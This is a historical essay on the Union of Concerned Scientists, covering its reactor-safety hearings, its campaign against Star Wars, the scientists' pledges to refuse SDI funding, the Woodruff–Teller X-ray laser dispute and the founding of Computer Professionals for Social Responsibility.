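The effort soon shrank. David Wright, a physicist who joined UCS much later, recounts in the organization's *The Seeds of Science Advocacy* (2019) that people went back to their classes and Gottfried returned to Cornell. Primack and von Hippel write in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1974) that a committed core kept writing popular explanations of new weapons. Other members took up air pollution in Boston. They lobbied the state health department for air standards and came to think it favoured industry. Their group, led by the physicist James MacKenzie, then published an exposé of how the department handled pesticides, pollution and meat inspection. In *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel credit the exposé with leading the governor to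 replace several top health officials.

UCS took up nuclear power, its best-known subject, partly by chance. In the spring of 1971 Dan Ford, a young economics graduate studying the costs of electricity at Harvard, noticed that the public had thirty days to request a hearing on a licence for the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts. A reporter put him in touch with MacKenzie, and UCS filed a petition hours before the deadline. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) expected anyone who intervened in a licensing case to take part fully, sometimes for months. The UCS scientists invited Ford to join them and organise the work.

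### The emergency core-cooling dispute

While preparing for Pilgrim, UCS learned from a Chicago citizens' group that a reactor safety device, the emergency core-cooling system, had failed in tests. A large reactor core held about a hundred tons of uranium in thin metal fuel rods, and circulating water kept the metal at about 600°F. If a pipe broke and the water escaped, the chain reaction would stop, but the radioactive products already in the fuel would give off enough heat to melt it. The emergency system had to flood the core again within about a minute. If it failed, the core could melt through the steel vessel within an hour and the concrete floor below within about a day.

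In late 1970, engineers at the AEC's testing station in Idaho tried a small model of an emergency cooling system. Escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe before it could cool the core. The model was too crude to show that a real reactor would fail the same way. But the designers of the real systems had relied almost entirely on computer calculations, which had predicted the wrong result.

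UCS publicised the failure at a press conference in July 1971, and two national television networks reported it that evening. The AEC had issued interim safety rules on 29 June, but every reactor operating or awaiting a licence could already meet them. Henry Kendall, the MIT physicist who became UCS's main technical expert, later admitted that he hadn't known even the most basic differences between the two main types of commercial reactor. He understood the physics, though, and needed to find only one weak assumption.

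Kendall and his colleagues found a flaw in the rule that the core would keep its shape. In experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, fuel rods had swelled and burst hundreds of degrees below the maximum permitted temperature, and the swelling could block the flow of water between them. The AEC had stopped funding these experiments in June 1971, soon after such results began to appear. When the UCS group visited Oak Ridge in November, the scientists there largely agreed with them, and the laboratory's associate director reported to AEC headquarters that Kendall was using its data properly.

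### The hearings of 1972–1973

In December 1971 a licensing board in New York told the AEC that it had serious questions about the interim rules. The AEC opened national hearings in January 1972, before a board of its own employees, to keep the issue from coming up in one local case after another. Ford and Kendall (1974) explain in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* that UCS served as the technical arm of a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. Ford questioned witnesses alongside the coalition's lawyer, Myron Cherry, although one board member called Ford an "instant expert". Kendall could attend only occasionally because he had to teach.

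The coalition could not subpoena documents, but after it threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, the AEC released most of the staff memoranda the coalition wanted. In one, written four weeks before the interim rules came out, the AEC's Morris Rosen and his deputy, Robert Colmar, had warned that the computer programs could not provide a clear basis for licensing. Colmar told the hearing that the rules were "a triumph of hope over reason". Other papers arrived in unmarked envelopes. AEC lawyers also accidentally gave Ford a list of hints for their witnesses, including "Never disagree with established policy."

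Several witnesses disagreed with the AEC's official testimony. When Cherry asked whether any member of the AEC task force could not support it, G. Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that lowering one variable by 20 percent, which was within measurement uncertainty, might turn an acceptable cooling system into one that could not prevent a meltdown. The task force's chairman disagreed, but conceded that Lauben understood the matter better than he did. P. L. Rittenhouse, a metallurgist at Oak Ridge, read out the names of 28 colleagues who he said shared his concerns. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, confirmed that AEC headquarters had censored his laboratory's reports.

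Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development for the AEC, insisted the rules were adequate and that he had written his testimony himself. Ford asked which documents he had consulted, and Shaw could not recall any. In August the industry's lawyers questioned Kendall for nearly two weeks without seriously damaging his case. Kendall readily agreed that many of the government's experts knew more about reactors than he did. He said their difficulty was "that they are not heard", and that he could speak more freely.

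This division of labour was effective, but the insiders took most of the risk, since Ford and Kendall had no AEC jobs to lose. Rosen lost his post as the hearings opened and later left the AEC. Haire lost his post after testifying, though officials denied that this was a reprisal. Oak Ridge's director could protect staff whom Shaw disliked only by moving them to work outside Shaw's authority.

### What the hearings changed

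Ford and Kendall argued that the AEC had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors until experiments showed that the cooling systems worked. But in the autumn of 1972, while the hearings were still under way, the AEC told its local boards to ignore the issue and proceed with licensing seventeen new plants. In December 1973 it adopted rules only slightly stricter than the interim ones. Kendall had called the changes largely "cosmetic" when the AEC's staff proposed them.

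The hearings had more effect on who controlled safety research. In May 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took research on conventional reactors away from Shaw, and he resigned a few weeks later. Primack and von Hippel, who wanted more scientists to do what Kendall had done, attribute the reorganisation partly to pressure from the coalition and partly to the change of leadership. Senator Howard Baker, whose home state of Tennessee included Oak Ridge, had proposed much the same change a year earlier. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Ford had said at the hearings that the AEC could not both promote and police nuclear power, but the hearings were only one of several pressures on Congress.

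Independent experts supported part of UCS's case. In 1975 Physics Today printed the summary of a study group's report on reactor safety, which recommended a greatly expanded research programme, a much smaller step than halting licensing. UCS had continued its criticism in November 1974, when it joined the Sierra Club in charging that a new AEC study seriously underestimated the danger of accidents (Gruss, 1974, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*).

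### Members, staff and money

In *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel argued that volunteers were not enough. A busy scientist would drop other work only for a full-blown crisis, and by then it was often too late to change a design cheaply. But full-time critics needed salaries, and money for scientists usually came from the federal government and industry, whose policies the critics might have to oppose.

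UCS came to rely on members and donors. It started with about fifty faculty signers. By 2009 it had 80,000 members and a staff of 130 in four cities, according to Physics Today's *Union of Concerned Scientists turns 40* (2009). EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded* gives a membership of more than 100,000, and UCS more recently put its staff at nearly 250. In the mid- to late 1980s, arms control took as much as three-quarters of the budget, according to EBSCO.

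### Counting battle stations

Most of that arms-control work opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In March 1984 a UCS panel that included Kendall, Gottfried, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published a study of space-based missile defense, and The New York Review of Books printed excerpts. The panel first assumed that the weapons would work as well as the laws of physics allow, with perfect mirrors and faultless software, and that the Soviet Union would do nothing in response. Even then, it found, laser stations in low orbit would have to "number in the thousands". The panel then listed cheap Soviet countermeasures, such as decoy missiles in fake silos and rockets that burn out before they leave the atmosphere. The Soviets could also attack the stations directly, or use cruise missiles, which weapons in space could not stop.

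A satellite in low orbit spends most of its time out of range of any one missile field, so a defense needs many satellites for each one in position to fire. The panel calculated that it would need 2,400 in total. Robert Jastrow, a physicist who had founded a NASA research institute and supported Reagan's plan, tested the figure with a polar map and a sheet of celluloid, which he turned around a pin to imitate the Earth's rotation. Jastrow (1984) reported in *The War Against "Star Wars"* that 50 orbits with four satellites each would be enough, and that computer studies at Livermore had reduced the total to 90.

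UCS had already begun to lower its estimate. One of its scientists gave Congress a figure of 800 satellites and explained that the panel had placed all the Soviet missiles at a single point, when their bases stretched along a 5,000-mile arc. The calculation had therefore wrongly treated many satellites as useless when they would have been within range of another base. After a further correction, UCS's book *The Fallacy of Star Wars* put the number at 300.

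Jastrow expected each satellite to cost at least a billion dollars. He reckoned that the corrected number made the system affordable within planned spending on strategic forces. He also complained that UCS had never told the press or Congress that its corrections made the president's idea more practical. Months after the report, a popular science magazine was still citing 2,400. Jastrow developed the charge in a 1985 book. According to bleu255's page on the book, which cites the historians Oreskes and Conway, Jastrow had founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which distributed reports and films supporting SDI and pressed public television stations to broadcast other views alongside their SDI programme.

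Jastrow's complaint about the correction was fair, because the panel had said that its assumptions favored the defense, and this error exaggerated the difficulty of defending. The error did not affect the argument about countermeasures, though, and Jastrow's 90 satellites needed lasers of at least 20 million watts, which nobody had built. He also calculated that three layers of defense, each stopping 80 percent of what reached it, would together stop more than 99 percent. About 72 of the 9,000 Soviet warheads in the UCS report would still get through.

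The panel had applied its estimate of "thousands" to satellites carrying interceptor rockets as well as to lasers, and the estimate has held up better for rockets. UCS later cited several studies in *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs* in which stopping even a few missiles required hundreds or thousands of such satellites. Still, outside reviewers might have caught the 1984 error before publication. Von Hippel (1981) had argued in *The emperor's new clothes* that policy analysis needs review by disinterested experts as much as physics does, and asked where such reviewers were.

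### The appeal of May 1985

On 30 May 1985 UCS released an appeal against SDI signed by more than 700 members of the National Academy of Sciences. The Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'* reports that 54 of the signers were Nobel laureates. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* puts the total at about 1,000 signers, including scientists outside the Academy. The signers asked the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate a total ban on testing and deploying weapons in space, and to suspend anti-satellite weapon tests in the meantime. Despite the newspaper's headline, the passages it quotes do not ask for an end to research, and the UCS panel had supported research that stayed within the ABM Treaty.

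UCS spent $90,000 on the campaign, while the government proposed to spend $26 billion on SDI over five years. In UCS's television commercial, an explosion interrupted a small boy reciting a nursery rhyme at his bedroom window. UCS also claimed in a full-page newspaper advertisement that there was "not a shred of scientific evidence" that the system would work. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate in physics, refused to sign UCS's statement, calling it "more polemic than science", and said that scientists should wait for the data. His objection applies more strongly to the advertisement than to the panel's study, which gave calculations critics could check.

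The two governments did not negotiate the ban. SDI eventually shrank from a planned deployment to a much smaller research programme, and EBSCO notes that both supporters and critics claimed victory. The appeal showed that many eminent scientists opposed SDI, but there is little evidence that it changed any decision. UCS also polled physicists about SDI, and other academics went further and refused SDI funding.

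### What professional advocacy gained and cost

In *Doing good while doing science*, the sociologist Kelly Moore (1993) compared UCS with Science for the People and the Scientists' Institute for Public Information. She found that such groups survived if they could deal regularly with other people and organisations, and that this ability depended on choices made within months of their founding. UCS partly fits this pattern. From the start, its professors wrote technical papers that reporters, legislators and citizens' groups could use. But Ford brought them the Pilgrim case two years later, and the reactor work that followed probably mattered as much as any early choice.

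The clearest gain from full-time work was continuity. When the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, UCS already had people who had studied reactor safety for eight years. Full-time work also made legal action practical. Ford could sit through months of hearings that Kendall had to miss, and UCS used information requests to obtain AEC records for reporters. According to EBSCO, UCS's later investigations led to the closure of two nuclear plants, Yankee Rowe in 1992 and Trojan in 1993. That may give UCS too much credit, since owners also close ageing plants because repairs cost too much.

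According to Wright, Kendall's group at first expected officials to act once they had the facts. But he adds that UCS was designed from the beginning to balance analysts with staff who worked to reach the public, the press and Congress. This made its research harder to ignore, though it also meant that the same organisation assessed the evidence and campaigned on it.

As UCS grew, working scientists became a minority of its members. EBSCO puts the share of physical scientists at about 20 percent. Critics have called the organisation's name misleading. Kendall replied that UCS was careful to make clear who its supporters were and circulated its statements among scientists before publishing them. That is a good defense of the statements, but someone who sees only the name could still think UCS is an organisation of scientists.

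Donations made the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) less dependent on the institutions it criticised, but it had to keep donors' attention. It describes its members as "everyday people" and has appealed for an emergency fund to resist "imminent political attacks". Klinger reported in *UCS Marks 20 Years As Advocate For The Wise Use Of Technology* that other activists envied its political influence but criticised it for following whatever was "hot". Its decades of work on reactors and missile defense count against that criticism.

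The charge of partisanship is harder to dismiss. Time's *A panel shoots down Star Wars* noted in 1984 that UCS supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, and called the panel's verdict "unsurprising". The Capital Research Center's *Green Watch* calls UCS a "science-themed political group". An organisation with known positions can still be right, but its mistakes do more damage to its credibility. Jastrow did not have to prove the panel dishonest, because its largest error supported the conclusion readers expected it to reach.

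Moore (2007) argues in *Disrupting Science*, a study of other groups, that scientists' activism helped weaken their political authority while making scientific claims more important in political debate. The dispute over satellites fits this argument well. Distinguished physicists were on both sides, so their reputations could not settle it, and each side had to attack the other's calculations.

### Present work

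UCS now focuses mainly on climate change, according to EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS)*, and also works on clean energy, nuclear safety, food and scientific integrity. In November 2026 it published *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, an article by one of its scientists. Al-Sayed (2026) considers whether the centres that Washington and Moscow set up under a 1987 agreement could be a model for a US–Chinese channel on AI incidents. These centres operate around the clock and exchange messages about arms-control agreements. She thinks a similar channel could help if, for example, an AI system broke into another country's critical infrastructure and that country's government had to decide whether the attack was deliberate.

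Al-Sayed also explains why the model might not work for AI. Governments control their own nuclear weapons and can report on them directly, but private companies develop the most advanced AI. Some recent hacking incidents became known only because the companies reported them. She concludes that a channel between governments would be pointless unless governments also regulated the companies.

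## Pledges to refuse Star Wars research money, 1985–1986

The National Academy members who signed the Union of Concerned Scientists' appeal in May 1985 wanted governments to ban weapons in space. Within weeks, university scientists were circulating a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). By the autumn of 1986, nearly 7,000 faculty members and graduate students had signed it.

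### The recruitment drive

The Pentagon created the SDI Organization in 1984. James Ionson, an astrophysicist from NASA, persuaded its director that the programme needed an office for basic research and difficult technical problems, which he then headed. The office received 3 percent of the total SDI account, according to Physics Today's *Ionson and Mense Leave SDIO*.

In March 1985 Ionson briefed 240 academics from 124 institutions and handed out a list of research topics, all "fully consistent" with the ABM Treaty. About 3,000 inquiries followed, and his office called the academic response "immediate and overwhelming". According to Physics Today, he also told university researchers that month that their participation would bring the programme "prestige and credibility" and "influence the Congress to be more generous".

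Ionson's office was treating professors' inquiries about grants as a sign of scientific support, though some may simply have needed research money, and university leaders objected. MIT's president, Paul Gray, accused the programme of trying to "short-circuit" public debate and use universities as political instruments. Ionson had also claimed that Caltech, MIT and Stanford belonged to consortiums for major SDI projects. Their presidents replied that the members were individual researchers or semi-autonomous centres such as Lincoln Laboratory. To calm the campuses, Ionson promised that no SDI work done on them would be classified. This addressed the main complaint of the Vietnam years, which was about secret research, but not the new complaint that the programme was presenting academic involvement as endorsement.

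Three years later, a reporter asked Ionson whether the government had set up his office partly to win support on campus. He called the idea "garbage, absolute garbage", according to Charles in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*. His remarks of March 1985 show that he saw the political benefit and advertised it, though they do not prove that winning campus support was the office's purpose.

### Two petitions become one

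At Cornell, the postdoctoral physicist David Wright and the graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund began a campaign against SDI grants in May 1985 and started circulating a petition among the faculty in mid-June. In an account printed in Physics Today, they argued that the programme depended "crucially on the participation of individual scientists and engineers", so refusing its money was a step towards stopping it. John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, started a separate petition, and the two groups later merged their texts into a national pledge.

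The American Physical Society (APS) reproduces parts of the joint version of the pledge. Its signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that individual researchers who took part would lend their institution's name to a dubious programme while its managers sought prestigious participants to impress Congress. They hoped to persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting SDI.

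Scientists who sign a pledge of this kind can withhold their labour, so that some of the research does not get done, or their endorsement, so that officials can no longer claim the support of scientists. Wright and Gronlund's first text relied more on withholding labour, while the joint text put more weight on withholding endorsement.

Withholding their labour gave the signers little leverage, because the weapons laboratories and aerospace companies would have kept working even under a complete academic boycott. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the SDI director, pointed out that very little SDI research was basic research. In fiscal 1988 Ionson's office had $108 million for about 550 contracts, roughly half of them at universities. If the university contracts were of average size, universities received about 1.5 percent of the SDI account.

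Scientists' endorsement was harder to replace than their work. If one professor turns down a contract, another can take it, but officials cannot easily claim a department's support after most of its members have publicly refused. The Cornell physicist David Mermin thought an individual disclaimer would not be enough, because every application for funding would convey an "implicit scientific endorsement" to Congress. Ionson had described much the same effect in March as an advantage of the program.

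### Who signed

By 9 October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to a Harvard Crimson editorial. Physics Today later wrote that about 2,300 physicists had signed within weeks of Ionson's March briefing, but that seems too early, since the Cornell petition did not reach the faculty until June. In May 1986 the organisers announced about 6,500 signatures, 3,700 from faculty and 2,800 from graduate students. The signers included 57 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. In October The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'* reported nearly 7,000 signatures and a share of nearly 60 percent, so the pledge had grown only slightly over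 the summer.

The 57 percent of professors in the leading departments who signed was a more informative figure than the total of 6,500 signatures. A total doesn't show how many people declined, and organisers can always raise it by visiting more campuses. Worden could reply that only a small percentage of the technical community had signed. The percentage takes into account those who did not sign, and the organisers took the departments from a ranking by the *Chronicle of Higher Education* rather than choosing them themselves. SDI's chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, had dismissed the programme's critics in the Los Angeles Times' *Bitter Debate* as "the same two dozen people who opposed the ABM", but he could not say that of more than half the professors in the leading departments.

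The share who signed varied by department. At Princeton, 42 of 56 physicists and 25 of 42 mathematicians signed, according to The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985). At Illinois, 53 of 73 physicists signed, according to Physics Today. At Harvard, only a third did. Those who did not sign may have supported SDI, disliked petitions, or wanted to keep the option of a grant.

Ionson replied that most signers worked in fields "not germane" to SDI. He had an obvious interest in saying so and gave no figures, but he was at least partly right. The director of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts, mainly those working on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams. A physicist whose field SDI would never have funded gave up nothing by signing. This is a serious weakness in the pledge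 as a boycott of labour. It matters less for the pledge as a public judgement of the programme because, according to the Princeton physicist and Nobel laureate Philip Anderson, most of the scientific questions about SDI needed very little specialised knowledge.

Some signers stood to lose research money. Peter Meyers, an assistant professor at Princeton, said that research money was now in the military and that "a huge chunk of it" was in SDI. In July 1985 Donald Hicks, who was about to become an undersecretary of defense, told senators that he was "not particularly interested" in funding people who were outspoken in rejecting the department's aims, "even for basic research". This threat of reprisal was broad because it covered all Pentagon grants. Sweet, who reported on the dispute for Physics Today, quotes an APS official's estimate that the Pentagon controlled 73 percent of federal research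 and development money.

### Academic freedom and the campus ban

Some of Cornell's activists at first wanted the university to ban SDI research. According to Joseph Ballantyne, the vice-president for research, they dropped the idea because they decided that judging projects on political and moral grounds would be an administrative nightmare and set a dangerous precedent. Ballantyne was describing his opponents' reasons, so his account may be incomplete. But the danger was real, since a university that can forbid missile-defense research on such grounds can also forbid research on arms control.

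MIT's provost, Francis Low, similarly argued that the academic freedom that let professors take public positions also let them choose their research, as long as the sponsor did not restrict publication or access. Cornell settled on a narrower rule, which required anyone applying to SDI to state in writing that the university did not allow classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. The rule gave the activists part of what they wanted without stopping anybody's work, but it could not remove the implicit endorsement that worried Mermin.

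A pledge restricts only the people who sign it, so it is easier to defend than a ban, but it can still put pressure on colleagues. Physics Today observed that the organisers evidently wanted to put moral pressure on scientists who were considering SDI work. A young physicist might well hesitate to take a grant that three-quarters of the department had publicly refused. Ballantyne had no sympathy with a ban but saw no real threat to people who wanted the money.

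Nolan (1985) raised a different objection in *A Disquieting Refusal*, a dissent in Harvard's student newspaper. He reminded the physicists that they were not policymakers, and argued that democracy weakens if every technical elite refuses to cooperate with elected leaders. This argument would be strong if the SDI signers' refusal could have stopped a programme that voters had chosen, but Congress could still fund the work and the Pentagon could hire other people. The signers were mainly trying to influence elected officials. Nolan's objection is also hard to apply consistently, because a government that can count scientists' participation as approval has to let them decline.

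### Polls, letters and the other side

Petitions attract people who already agree with them. To get a more representative picture, the Union of Concerned Scientists hired a polling firm to interview 549 physicists, whom it picked at random from the APS membership directory. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* gives the results, which the union released in March 1986:

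| SDI activity | In favor | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic laboratory research | 77% | 21% |
| Testing of systems | 43% | 49% |
| Deployment | 23% | 62% |

The physicists considered SDI a step in the wrong direction, 54 percent to 29, and expected the Soviet Union to find effective countermeasures, 83 percent to 11. Many thought a defense of missile silos could work, and pluralities supported other new weapons, including the Trident submarine and the Stealth bomber. So general hostility to the military does not explain the result. The survey's sponsor opposed SDI, but the random sample makes the survey the best evidence of what American physicists thought. With 549 respondents, the difference on testing is too small to show which side was ahead.

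The poll supports the signers' opinion of SDI as a weapon, but not a boycott of research. More than three-quarters of physicists favoured the kind of laboratory work that Ionson's office was offering to universities, so the organisers could not claim that most physicists wanted the research to stop. A person could still want the research to continue but decline to do it under a programme that counted participants as supporters.

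Polls of the National Academy of Sciences found stronger opposition. William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, wrote to all 1,505 members living in the United States and received 530 replies, with 461 against SDI and 20 for it. His letter opened by calling SDI "doomed to failure", which probably discouraged supporters from answering. A Cornell institute polled 663 members in relevant fields. According to The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI*, 78 percent of the respondents strongly doubted that a defense could be made survivable and cost-effective within 25 years. The American public was more hopeful. In a November 1985 CBS News/New York Times survey, 58 percent thought such a system could work and 27 percent thought it could not.

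Staff at industrial and government laboratories wrote an open letter instead of a pledge. They had little control over where their funding came from, so for some, refusing SDI money would have meant resigning. The sponsors, Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986), included J. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos for 26 years, and Kenneth Thompson, co-author of the Unix operating system. In the letter, dated 19 June 1986, they complained that the administration was giving the false impression of "virtually unanimous support" among scientists. They asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research while it compared the programme with other ways of strengthening national security. By October more than 2,000 current and former laboratory staff had signed.

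The laboratory letter asked for less than the pledge, and its request came close to the views found in the random poll. It also helped to answer a common complaint from SDI's supporters, that outsiders could not judge a programme whose data were largely secret, because several of the letter's sponsors had worked at weapons laboratories. Livermore had also given Hans Bethe a two-day briefing in the hope of winning him over, but he remained opposed to SDI.

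The pledge had counterparts abroad. More than 500 British scientists, including 22 Fellows of the Royal Society, promised to refuse SDI money, and a trade union of researchers and technicians campaigned to keep the contracts out of British laboratories. In Canada, 750 science and engineering faculty members signed a petition that called SDI a violation of the ABM Treaty.

Supporters of SDI also formed a group, the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, which had about 90 members in the spring of 1986, half of them physicists. Its acting chairman was Frederick Seitz of Rockefeller University, and its members included John Wheeler and Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. They told a Senate subcommittee that it was "unscientific and unwise" to oppose SDI hastily at such an early stage. A spokesman claimed that the vast majority of scientists were "either pro or neutral".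 His claim conflicts with the random poll's results on deployment but not on research.

### Roy Woodruff and the X-ray laser

Roy Woodruff, the associate director in charge of nuclear weapons design at the Livermore laboratory, objected from inside the programme. Physicists at Livermore were working on an X-ray laser, which would use the energy of a nuclear explosion to drive beams that could destroy missiles. Edward Teller, the laboratory's most famous physicist, was writing to senior officials about the laser, and Woodruff thought the letters were "overly optimistic and technically incorrect".

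The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, reconstructed the dispute in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988). In December 1983 Teller told the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, that test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a letter explaining that many questions of basic physics were still open. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, said he preferred that Woodruff not send it, and Woodruff did not. Batzel reasoned that Keyworth was a physicist and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

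A year later Teller wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze about Super-Excalibur, a much brighter version. He said a single module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Livermore had not tested the concept in a nuclear explosion. In another draft letter, Woodruff called such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send it, this time because the draft discussed budgets outside the normal process.

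Woodruff was able to speak to some of the people Teller had written to. He met Keyworth briefly and Nitze for about two hours, though he left Nitze nothing in writing. He never reached the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, who had received a similar letter, or the director of the CIA, whom Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had briefed. Teller also had an appointment with Reagan on 11 June 1985. In a White House memorandum about it, *Dr. Edward Teller’s Visit With the President*, Keyworth (1985) expected Teller to concentrate on "the bomb-pumped laser".

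Woodruff resigned his post that October. He denied any connection with a recent magazine report on the laser's problems. His dispute with Teller became public only two years later, after he had filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory. He said the laboratory had forced him out and reduced him to entry-level status, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*. The university promised him a suitable position, and in December 1987 he took over Livermore's treaty verification programme. He moved to Los Alamos in 1990.

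The GAO did not fully support Woodruff. It found that Livermore's official statements, including some of Woodruff's own, resembled most of the claims he had challenged. In January 1984, for example, he wrote that two of the three measurements Teller cited were in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". Livermore scientists disagreed about how accurate Teller's statements were. Representative Fortney Stark called the report misleading and biased and demanded that the GAO retract it, but the GAO refused.

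However, the GAO did not look for official statements that matched Teller's most extravagant claim, about the desk-sized module. When a House committee asked Batzel about that claim in February 1986, he answered that there were no data to support it. Woodruff's criticism was therefore well supported on Super-Excalibur's promise as a weapon, but less so on the earlier test results. His case also shows that an internal correction can do little when a superior can stop it by stating a preference. Soon after the report appeared, the Secretary of Energy warned weapons scientists not to disagree in public (Los Angeles Times, *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*).

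### What the boycott changed

In May 1986 neither side expected the pledge to cripple the research. Ionson said it would have no impact "whatsoever", and Gronlund conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it". The SDI office reported that it had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research in the first months of that year and could fund only a tenth of them. If 57 percent of those applicants had withdrawn, almost 1,300 proposals would have remained for about 300 awards. The office may have lost some of its better applicants to the boycott, but it still had more than enough to fill its contracts. By fiscal 1988 Ionson's contracts supported some 2,200 scientists, engineers and graduate students. One recipient, the Cornell electrical engineer J. R. Shealy, used SDI money to study the growth of semiconductor crystals.

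Kogut's test was instead whether the signers could slow SDI's growth. He said in October 1986 that this would give Congress time to reassess the programme, and that Congress would then end it. Growth did fall well short of Reagan's plans. Congress provided $1.4 billion for fiscal 1985. For 1986 Reagan asked for $3.7 billion and Congress authorised $2.75 billion, while a House panel proposed to spend only $2.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Votes $2.5 Billion for ‘Star Wars’ Research*. He asked for $5.4 billion for 1987. The Congressional Budget Office (1987) put the Pentagon's request for 1988 at $5.2 billion. If Ionson's $108 million was 3 percent of the account, the programme received about $3.6 billion that year. The Heritage Foundation, which supported SDI, complained in *Congress's SDI Cuts Deserve a Bush Veto* that the programme received $13 billion of the $26 billion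 planned for its first five years.

These figures fit Kogut's hopes, but the pledge was at most one cause among several. Opponents in Congress already had other arguments. By the end of February 1985, before either petition existed, the programme had spent only 2.5 percent of that year's money, and Representative Norman Dicks expected critics to point to this when the federal deficit was so large. Reagan himself blamed "budget pressures" for the cuts that Congress was considering in 1986. That spring, aides to three Democratic senators interviewed more than 75 people involved in SDI work and found nothing to justify officials' talk of "incredible" progress. Kogut's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* claims that the campaign convinced many members of Congress, but Kogut was one of its organisers. For the ABM Treaty, Melvin Laird testified that opposition in Congress had changed his position,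 but no comparable evidence connects the SDI pledge to a vote.

The pledge probably made it harder to claim that scientists were enthusiastic about SDI. In 1985 SDI officials could cite thousands of inquiries as evidence of that enthusiasm. A year later, reporters could point out that a majority of the leading physics faculties had signed the pledge, and Worden was acknowledging the signers' "strong feelings" while arguing that they were few. This was a limited success for withholding endorsement. SDI still received more money in 1988 than in 1985, and it received $4.1 billion in 1992. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993) reports that the United States had spent more than $30 billion on the program by 1993, when the Secretary of Defense announced the "end of the Star Wars era" after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

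The American Physical Society responded more slowly than its members. In January 1986 Jay Orear, a Cornell physicist, asked its council to warn the public that a perfect defense of the population was a "scientific hoax". The council appointed a committee to consider whether to make any statement, according to Physics Today's *APS and SDI* (1986). The society had also commissioned a technical study of directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams) under Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories.

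The panel reported in April 1987 that progress on these weapons was still too limited to judge whether they could work in a missile-defense system, and that an answer was a decade or more away. Gwynne, in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, notes that this cast doubt on recent decisions to deploy simple forms of SDI quickly. SDI's supporters questioned whether the panel should have interpreted its subject so broadly. The study did not endorse the signers' view that SDI was hopeless, and it left room for the research they had refused to do. But it was harder to dismiss than a petition, because critics had to answer its technical findings and could not simply count who had signed. The study covered only the weapons, not the computers that would have to control them. The software engineer David Parnas had resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985 over that problem.

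## Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and the software argument

Physicists who opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) argued mostly about lasers, satellites and decoys. Computer scientists argued that even if every sensor and weapon worked, a program would have to coordinate them within minutes, and nobody could test that program realistically before a nuclear war. Members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) spread this argument in talks, articles and a travelling slide show. The software engineer David Parnas stated it most fully when he resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985.

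### From a mailing list to a national organisation

Computer specialists had opposed missile defense before. In the late 1960s Daniel McCracken organised a group of computer professionals against the antiballistic missile (ABM). *Who Speaks for Science?*, an R&D World report on a talk by the historian Rebecca Slayton, lists computer professionals among the scientists who spoke out in both the ABM and SDI debates. Another early group, Computer People for Peace, included Terry Winograd, who later became president of CPSR.

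CPSR began in 1981 as an internal mailing list at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) for people worried about nuclear war. One of its founders, Severo Ornstein, had started his career on SAGE, the computerised air-defense system of the 1950s. Graduate students and researchers from Stanford soon joined the discussions. PARC was known as a place to do computing research without applying for Pentagon money, according to Finn and DuPont's *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020), a history based on archives and interviews with seven leading members. The founders could therefore criticise the field's main funder at less risk than most of their academic colleagues.

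Xerox's managers neither supported the activism nor threatened anyone over it. Engineers on defense contracts had more to lose, and members of another Silicon Valley group risked their security clearances. CPSR's difficulties were milder. A major computing conference refused it booth space, and some members missed opportunities because so much of the field's research money came from the military.

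CPSR chose its name in the summer of 1982 and registered as a non-profit early in 1983. It borrowed its system of local chapters from Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group opposed to nuclear war. The doctors had also shown that professionals could take a moral position by explaining what they knew. CPSR's published guidelines limited it mainly to education and ruled out lobbying for specific legislation.

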